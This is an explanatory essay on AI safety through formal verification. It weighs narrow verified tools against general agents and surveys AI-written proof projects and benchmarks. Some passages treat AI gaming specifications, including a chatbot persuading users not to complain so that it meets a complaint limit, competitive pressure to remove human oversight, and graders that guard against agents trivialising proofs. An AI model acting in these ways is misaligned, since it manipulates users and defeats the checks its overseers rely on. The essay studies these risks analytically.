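Deploying narrow tools instead of the general model has four drawbacks. The first is that some tasks can't be given to a verified tool at all. This is less of a problem for routine software work, since Ma and colleagues could write specifications for all 500 issues in their benchmark.

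Guarantees are harder to give for open-ended tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything in the user's life, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The requirement could instead cover only advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking that would take a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

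A measurable substitute for a goal may fail once an AI optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a chatbot's specification limited complaints, the chatbot could meet it by persuading users that complaining is pointless.

Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than one of its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian. The proof then has to allow for mistakes in the image recogniser.

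### Performance lost to provable designs

*Provably safe systems* predicts that replacing a neural network with verified software will not reduce performance. It argues that networks are special in how they learn, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. The paper reports no measurements of such a replacement.

The cases described earlier include both gains and losses in speed. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran faster than the usual ones, but CompCert's code was slower than GCC's, and a short driving program was slower than the network it imitated.

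In all these cases, a person or a machine could write the method as a program. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. For such tasks, people have to keep the neural network and try to certify it.

Image classifiers are usually required to be robust, meaning that no change to the image below a certain size alters the answer. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correct answers that come with a proof of robustness, so it can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

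An example shows two reasons for the gap. Suppose a network must classify whether a number, evenly distributed between −1 and 1, is positive. The specification allows the input to change by up to 0.1.

| Case | Inputs that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy of a perfect classifier | All | 100% |
| Certified accuracy with an exact verifier | Those more than 0.1 from zero | 90% |
| Certified accuracy if the verifier's bounds are twice as wide as necessary | Those more than 0.2 from zero | 80% |

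The first 10% is lost because the specification requires the same answer on both sides of a real boundary, and a better verifier can't recover it. Tighter bounds would recover the other 10%. Developers can also train a network to have tighter bounds, but this often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images because it makes the network less sensitive to small details, some of which help it classify them.

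A general model can write a policy as code instead of acting directly, and the code then runs without the model. In the grid worlds described earlier, a language model wrote rules of this kind, and they passed the check in unfamiliar worlds more often than the other methods did.

Written policies also cost less to run. A controller that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. At a tenth of a cent per decision, a general model would cost about $86 a day, whereas each of GPT-5's attempts to write a whole controller cost about nine cents. The written controller can also respond much faster than the model.

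However, the controller can't respond to events that its author left out, such as the repair to the pipe. A compromise is to let the general model watch for such events and write a new controller when one occurs. The checker must accept the new version before it replaces the old one.

### Good artifacts rejected

Checkers and provers also reject some artifacts that would have worked. Clover rejected about one correct program in eight, and in one test Alive2 failed to validate a third of the correct optimizations. Trivet proved all of those optimizations correct, so a better prover can reduce this loss.

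The harm from a rejection depends on what can be used instead. If good optimizations save 10% of running time and the checker rejects a third of them, the average saving falls to just under 7%, and the programs whose optimizations were rejected still run in their original form. If the checker rejects the only controller for a new machine, the machine can't run at all.

A cautious specification can cause the same kind of loss. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss requirements that would be enough for safety but are stricter than necessary, such as the requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would exclude many helpful systems along with the dangerous ones.

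### Work when the task changes

A general model can often handle a changed task when given a new instruction, while a verified artifact may need a new specification, program and proof. AI has made many proofs easy to produce, but people still have to review the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect this burden to fall over time. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new AI system, while a good specification and verification method can serve many systems. This saves work when the AI changes but the task stays the same. If the task changes, part of the specification has to change too. If a review takes 40 hours, a specification that lasts five years needs an average of 8 hours of review a year, while one that changes every month needs 480.

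Many users can share the cost of developing a narrow tool. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose manufacturer can collect experience from the whole fleet and send every car the same update. With *N* cars, the development cost per car is 1/*N* of the total. A controller built for one unusual factory has no other users to share its development cost.

### Will general agents outcompete narrow tools?

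Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition may push people towards general agents even if narrow tools are safer. A tool AI only gives information for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself.

The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits the speed of a process. If human decisions take up half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed, so companies have a strong reason to remove the human.

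The other part concerns intelligence. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also refrain from acting when acting doesn't help. Branwen concludes that the best agent is always at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when to act.

Others add that the boundary between tools and agents is hard to maintain. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies build agents because their customers want them, and that training for effectiveness tends to make AI behave more like an agent anyway.

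Drexler replies that people value AI for the services it provides, and that no single service needs every ability. Meeting new demands requires the ability to develop new services, but the product itself doesn't need that ability. Some services can be agents with bounded tasks, and one service can coordinate the rest, so a user might not notice any difference from a general assistant.

This reply is partly true by definition, since Drexler defines the collection of services as covering everything a general agent could do. It doesn't settle whether many coordinated services cost more to build and run than one agent. Drexler also expected general agents to require conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of ordinary development. A single general model can now write controllers, compilers and proofs, which weakens that argument. Drexler still thought people would probably build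 general agents unless someone actively prevented it.

The economic argument is weaker against these narrow agents, because they act without waiting for a person. They may even be faster than the general model. If a general model takes a second to decide and the rest of the process takes a hundredth of a second, replacing the model with fast code can make the process about a hundred times as fast. The argument from intelligence still applies, since a fixed program can't decide to collect new data or change its method.

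But a comparison of ability leaves out the cost of failure. Suppose two agents do the same job, and a serious failure costs $1 million:

| Agent | Earnings per day | Chance of serious failure per day | Average result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | −$900 |
| Narrow | $80 | 1 in 1 million | $79 |

An owner who pays for failures should choose the narrow agent. If other people bear the loss, the owner compares $100 with $80 and chooses the general one. The outcome of the competition therefore depends partly on who is liable for the damage.

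### When proved parts interact

Another problem with replacing one general model with many narrow agents is that each agent can meet its specification while the whole system fails. Suppose two shops use pricing programs. The first must set its price at 0.99 times its competitor's, and the second at 1.25 times its competitor's. After each has responded once, prices are 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 times as high as before. After 20 rounds they are about 71 times as high as at the start, although both programs meet their specifications. A maximum price in either specification would prevent this, but someone who considers only one program may see no need for it.

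Parts can also fail by waiting for each other. Suppose two programs are each proven to send a message eventually if they receive one. If each waits for the other to start, neither ever sends anything, yet both satisfy their guarantees. The two proofs together don't establish that a message will arrive, because each guarantee depends on the other. The designer has to specify which program starts.

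Drexler warns that linked services might unintentionally start to behave like a single agent, and calls for more research into how to avoid this. Ten services form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Some problems appear only when three or more services interact, so checking every pair would not find them all.

Checking the whole system at once would find such problems, but the number of states multiplies with each added part. Ten controllers with four states each have more than a million combined states. Engineers therefore prefer to check each part against a contract that lists its assumptions about the other parts and its own guarantees. They then prove that the contracts together imply the requirement for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some AI components have no formal specification to use as a contract, and point to methods that try to infer contracts automatically.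 Ammann lists rules for combining models and proofs among the programme's aims.

### Can anyone model physical and social harm?

Critics see the world model as the main weakness of these proposals. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather people think directly about what could go wrong. As an example, the speaker cites the proposal in *Provably safe systems* that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof that their products are safe for humans, and compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

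The same difficulty arises in software. Engineers can prove that a program protects its own memory, but they would need a model of every server it might reach to prove that its messages will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's server.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes from a survey of the research that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. A model that predicts ordinary driving well can still be wrong about skidding on ice, so a planner that relies on it may choose a dangerous manoeuvre that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

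Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan with a proof of safety for *n* steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For a controller that acts ten times a second, with *ε* at one in a million, this gives:

| Time in use | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
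|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36,000 | 96% |
| One day | 864,000 | 42% |

The real probability may be much higher, because not every error in the model causes harm. But the guarantee weakens quickly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving some systems only for a limited time. They also recommend a run-time monitor and a backup controller, like those in ModelPlex and Simplex. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models whose errors people can measure, which would help them estimate *ε*.

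Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, but a proof can cover a range of possible behaviours. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes one second to brake evenly to a stop, and must stop before anyone reaches it. It covers half a metre while braking. If people move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot has to start braking when someone is 2.5 metres away. If the proof also has to cover sprinters at 8 metres per second, that distance grows to 8.5 metres. The guarantee is then more reliable, but the robot might never get down a busy corridor.

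Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it sounds because a safety proof has to cover every possible plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, though they may still be false.

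Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. One of the easier goals they list is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If people supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine rejects them, so it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

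### Tasks that suit narrow tools

The exchange is most favourable when a task has several of these features:

- **People can state the requirement briefly, or a trusted older program already defines the right answer.** Compiler optimizations have this advantage.
- **The requirement concerns data, or a physical system whose behaviour stays within known limits.** The world model can then be simple or unnecessary.
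- **The artifact runs often and the task changes rarely.** This spreads the cost of reviewing the specification over many uses.
- **A rejected artifact has an acceptable substitute.** The user can keep the older version or switch to a simple backup.
- **The artifact has few connections to other agents.** There are then fewer interactions for the specification to miss.
- **Failures are expensive, and the owner pays for them.** The owner then has a reason to accept lower performance.

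A firewall has most of these features. Its input and output are network messages, it handles many of them, and its owner can keep using the old firewall if the checker rejects a replacement. A household robot has few of these features, because every home is different, people's needs change, and much of what they want is hard to specify. A narrow tool can still do part of the robot's job. The general model could decide what to tidy and where to put it, while a verified shield limits the speed and force of the robot's arm whenever a person is within reach.

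## How far does verification scale?

A firewall may be a good candidate for a narrow tool in every other respect but still be too large or too complicated to verify. Verification is limited by scale, which is the size of the artifact a proof can cover in lines of code or machine instructions, and by scope, which is the range of systems and properties that proofs can handle. Widening the scope might mean covering programs with several threads, or proving that a program gives the right answer as well as that it never crashes. AI models greatly increased the scale of verification in 2026. Scope grows more slowly because someone has to formally describe each new kind of system and state each new property before a generator can start on the proof.

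### The cost of seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 was for years the standard example of a large verified program. Its proof shows that its C code meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the project took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would need 23 million lines of proof and about 2,300 person-years.

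Verification remained laborious even with experience. The seL4 engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel, according to the team's retrospective, cited in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026).

Nearly all of that effort went into finding the proofs. A proof assistant can check a finished proof without human help, and Langley points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. A proof can therefore be long, ugly and unreadable. In practice, though, people have to repair proofs when the code changes, which is easier if the proofs have a clear structure. A sufficiently complicated proof can also use up the checker's memory.

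### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest application of AI to this problem so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem. The collaboration started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed random data to a library and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software.

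Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into theorems:

1. They compiled an existing fuzz test, together with the library it tests, into a program for RISC-V processors.
2. They stated the outcome that the test expects as a property of the compiled program, for all inputs up to a fixed size.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which amounts to this:

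> On every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally. It does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at some point in the code.

Because the libraries already had fuzz tests, nobody had to write 123 specifications from scratch. But the guarantee covers only what the tests check. If a test decompresses some data and ignores the result, a decompressor that always returned nothing would pass. If the test also asserts that compressing and then decompressing returns the original, the proof covers that too. The proof doesn't cover functions the test never calls.

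Claude proved the property for 239 tests in 123 libraries in a few weeks. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. (Keles gives a billion lines for the same project, perhaps counting drafts or other parts of the work.)

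| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one artifact | 8,700 lines of C | About 18,000 RISC-V instructions |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 600,000 |
| Ratio | 23 per line of C | 33 per instruction |
| Property | The code does what its specification requires | The program does not crash |

A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer relative to what they verify than seL4's, although they establish less. That length would have made the project impossible for human authors. Just reading the 180 million lines, at one line a second for eight hours a day, would take about 25 working years. To rely on the result, a person has to read only the theorem, the test and the formal description of the machine.

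That description assumes a single-threaded program with all its library code in one file, a fixed amount of memory, and a particular model of Linux. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the remaining dangers. The proofs also cover RISC-V code, not the more common x86, which Leip describes as notably harder to model.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug could make libexpat, a library for reading XML files, write past the end of its allotted memory. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the changed version, so users don't benefit from it until they install the fix. Claude could not prove some other targets at all. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and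 the parts that users have to trust.

The project also produced two proofs of correct behaviour. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib agrees with the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all in known edge cases.

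### Thousands of lemmas without a failure

A proof that is easy to check is also easier to find, because the generator can make mistakes and try again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tests how far this goes with a system called Aria. The main target was Iris, a Rocq library for proving things about programs whose threads share memory.

Such proofs are hard because they must cover every order in which the threads might act. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Iris uses separation logic, which lets people reason about separate regions of memory independently. If a thread uses only its own region, a proof about that thread stays valid whatever the other threads do elsewhere. Even so, a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove.

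Aria works through a list of lemmas one at a time:

1. It gives the name of a lemma to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent reads the file to find the statement, the definitions and the earlier lemmas.
2. The agent writes a complete proof in any way it likes.
3. The surrounding program rejects edits that import new modules, leave gaps or assume what they should prove. It also checks that the agent has not dropped or altered the lemma.
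4. Rocq's kernel checks the proof. If it fails, the agent receives the failing step and the goal that remained, and may try again, up to thirty times in all.

The system proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules with no expert help. It also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, including the locks that control access to shared memory. Most earlier systems, tested on other collections, proved 12% to 48% of their targets.

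If each of the thirty attempts at a lemma succeeded independently with probability 0.2, the chance that all thirty would fail is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. That would mean about five expected failures over 4,257 lemmas. Aria had none, so either its attempts were usually more likely to succeed than that or the feedback improved later attempts.

Memory may also have helped, since Iris dates from 2015 and Opus 4.7 could well have seen many of the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated into the Lean version of Iris. Aria proved them all, but Rocq versions already existed. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because its agent proved more than 90% of the theorems it tried from a project published after its language model was released.

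RAIN tries to reduce the cost of proof search. When a step fails, Rocq may report only that it found no matching term, leaving the agent to guess the goal at that point. RAIN inserts a query just before the failing step to show the agent the goal and the available assumptions. It also temporarily skips the failed branch so that the agent can see errors in later branches at the same time. RAIN proved 90.3% of a sample from a large collection of Rocq theorems. Its success rate was similar to those of general coding agents, but it cost 49% less than Claude Code with one model and 17% less than OpenAI's Codex with another.

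Older provers did especially poorly on long proofs. Zhou and colleagues cite one for seL4 that proved 77% of its theorems overall but only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs had more than ten lines. It chose one step at a time, so an early mistake could ruin the rest of the proof. RAIN and Aria write the whole proof and can revise any part of it.

### Whole repositories

In all these tests, somebody had already decided which lemmas to prove. Iris's developers had divided a large body of theory into thousands of manageable steps, in a workable order. *Vero* tests agents without that help. Its 43 projects come from real software, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from projects already written for verification. Each has fixed definitions, function signatures and specifications in Lean. In the main version of the task, the agent must write every function and prove every specification.

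The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Ten were not completed by any agent tested, even when the agents received working code and only had to write the proofs. On the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications.

Scoring explains part of the difference from Aria. A Vero project has 63 specifications on average, and one unproved specification fails the whole project, since a bug could remain there. An agent that proved each specification independently with probability 0.99 would complete about 53% of projects of that size. Actual failures are not independent, however, and the unsolved projects mostly involve properties that several modules must maintain together, or mathematical theories specific to the project.

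Suppose a bank program keeps its accounts in a list of names and balances. To close an account, it removes the first entry with the customer's name. The specification says that a closed account no longer exists, which holds only if no name appears twice in the list. That condition is an invariant of the whole program, much as a loop invariant is of a loop. The specification doesn't mention it, so the agent has to think of it. The agent must then prove that every operation, including opening and importing accounts, preserves it. If the import function can create duplicates, the agent can't prove that the closing function meets the specification without changing the code.

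Vero's agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first building a set of lemmas that many proofs could share. This also limits how much retries can help, because an agent that chooses the wrong invariant may have to discard every proof that uses it, whereas Aria loses only one attempt at one lemma when it writes a bad proof.

Letting agents choose the code helped on some projects and hurt on others. Agents could replace a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that meets the same specifications. On harder projects, though, their rewrites broke proofs or caused build errors in other modules.

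Planning on this scale is possible, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Lean's main mathematical library. The model was comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion output tokens (pieces of text), or about 200,000 per intermediate theorem.

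The agents failed in early attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on each other. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and they could search plain-language descriptions to find theorems worth reusing. Humans gave only occasional hints about priorities.

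This suggests that Vero's agents lacked organisation as well as ability. Software may still be harder in one respect, because nobody publishes a list of the invariants for an ordinary program, whereas the Fermat agents followed a published proof that already contained the main ideas.

### An audit of the specifications

In Vero's audit, agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it. The audit exposed errors that manual review had missed. To make such proofs possible, the curators wrote each specification as a statement that can be applied to any implementation. An agent could then try to prove that the statement was false for the reference code, or for every implementation.

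One of Vero's examples is a bank in which a newly created account must have a balance of zero. This specification applies only if the account does not already exist. Suppose the curators had left out that condition and the reference code left existing accounts unchanged. An agent could ask the program to create an account that already holds 5 and show that the balance is still 5, which violates the specification. The curators would then have to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

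The grader also protects the specifications from the agents. It copies only the agent-editable parts into a fresh version of the project, rejects proofs that rely on new axioms, and uses a language model to look for definitions that would make a proof trivial.

### A program from a plain-language description

Vero supplies the specifications, but most software starts with requirements in ordinary language. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of the 47 basic instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor and asked for a program that executes them. The agent first separated the calculations from input, output and other contact with the outside world. It wrote the calculations and their proofs in Rocq, and a conversion tool translated the verified functions into C++. The agent finished in 30 minutes without human help.

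One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to another part of the program and stores a return address. It adds an offset to the number in one register to get the new address, clears the last bit, and stores the address of the following instruction in a second register. Suppose JALR is at address 100, the offset is 8 and register 5, which holds 200, serves both purposes:

| Order of operations | Register 5 afterwards | Next address |
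|---|---|---|
| Read register 5, then store the return address (correct) | 104 | 208 |
| Store the return address, then read register 5 | 104 | 112 |

Tests that always use two different registers would miss this mistake. The agent's specification rules it out by defining the new address in terms of the value the register held before the instruction. Other specifications define what must not change, such as the memory and all the other registers. Without them, an instruction could give the right result while corrupting something else undetected.

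The finished program has 1,859 lines of Rocq and 2,848 lines of generated C++. It passed 265 tests written by a language model and ran on 98.2 million fuzz inputs without crashing. The proofs do not cover the conversion to C++ or the code that handles input and output.

The agent wrote both the specifications and the program, and a language model wrote the tests, so all three could reflect the same misreading of the requirements.

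Fang and Xiong also gave the agent 30 minutes to do the same work in Dafny, and it did not finish. They think Rocq helped by showing exactly what remained to be proved, while Dafny's solver often just timed out. This is only a plausible explanation, because there was only one run in each language.

### When the software changes

Software usually changes after someone has proved it correct. How much of the proof still holds after a change depends mostly on whether the proof is modular, meaning that the proof about each function relies only on the contracts of the functions it calls, not on their code.

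Suppose ten functions form a chain in which each calls the next, and a programmer rewrites the last one. If its contract stays the same, only its own proof needs replacing. If each proof had instead depended on the code of the functions further down the chain, all ten might need work. If the contract has to change, the proof of the function that calls it must also be checked again. As long as that function still meets its own contract, the other eight proofs are unaffected.

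A broken proof can also be a useful warning. Suppose a program sorts a list in ascending order and then searches it with the binary search described earlier. Switching to a faster sorting function with the same contract doesn't affect the proof of the search. If somebody changes the sort to descending order, the proof fails because the search would now give wrong answers.

The seL4 team used the term "proof engineering" for arranging proofs so that they survive changes. Langley suggests that this may matter much less once a generator can write a new proof after each change. But the Fermat project still benefited from modularity. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which made Lean compile faster and use fewer resources.

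Proofs about compiled programs are more fragile. An extra instruction near the start can shift the address of everything after it, and a new compiler version can change the whole file even if the source is unchanged. Whoever maintains such a proof needs a way to generate a new one for every release.

### Python, threads and neural networks

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) is an ongoing attempt to verify a program that has no precise specification. Python has a reference manual, but in unusual cases CPython's behavior defines the language. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The copies include awkward details, such as C arithmetic that wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. A function counts as finished only after a second agent has reviewed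 it.

By 9 November 2026, the project had 4,071 finished functions and 613,318 lines of Lean, but much of CPython remained:

| Part of CPython | Share finished |
|---|---|
| Grammar rules | 100% |
| Built-in types | 35% |
| Parser | 31% |
| Modules written in C | 19% |
| Interpreter core | 10% |
| Standard library | 9% |
| Whole program | 16% |

The work has produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can make ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those to the C code. When CPython's developers change a function, agents will have to update both its Lean copy and the proofs.

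The scope of verification can lag behind AI models' ability to write proofs. For example, Aria's lemmas about Rust's locks concern threads that share memory, so models can already write difficult proofs of this kind. But the proofs about compiled libraries and about the x86 program both assume a single thread. Extending them to multiple threads requires a formal description of how threads interact on a real processor, which users would also have to trust.

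Better proof-writing also helps less when checking takes a lot of computation. This was the case for many of the controllers in *Natural Synthesis* and for the neural controllers described earlier, which had at most ten state variables.

### A forecast from December 2025

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast, mainly on economic grounds, that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Cheaper proofs would make it worthwhile to verify far more software, and AI-written code would create a need for verification because a proof could replace human review. Kleppmann thought proof scripts were especially suitable for language models to write because the checker would reject any invalid proof.

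Eleven months later, Keles wrote that this had happened. New verification companies had appeared, and the leaders of several major coding tools were discussing proofs. Keles also noticed that people had gone from asking how to prove a particular thing to asking what they still couldn't prove. These are signs of interest, but they don't show what share of new software comes with a proof.

The forecast about cost has held up well. Claude needed a few weeks for 239 compiled programs, each with a longer proof than seL4's. Kleppmann's confidence in proof checkers was less justified. He considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, but Lean's kernel accepted several in the summer of 2026. Proofs also can't yet replace review of AI-written code in general. The best agent in Vero failed to complete 16 of the 43 projects, even though people had already written all the specifications.
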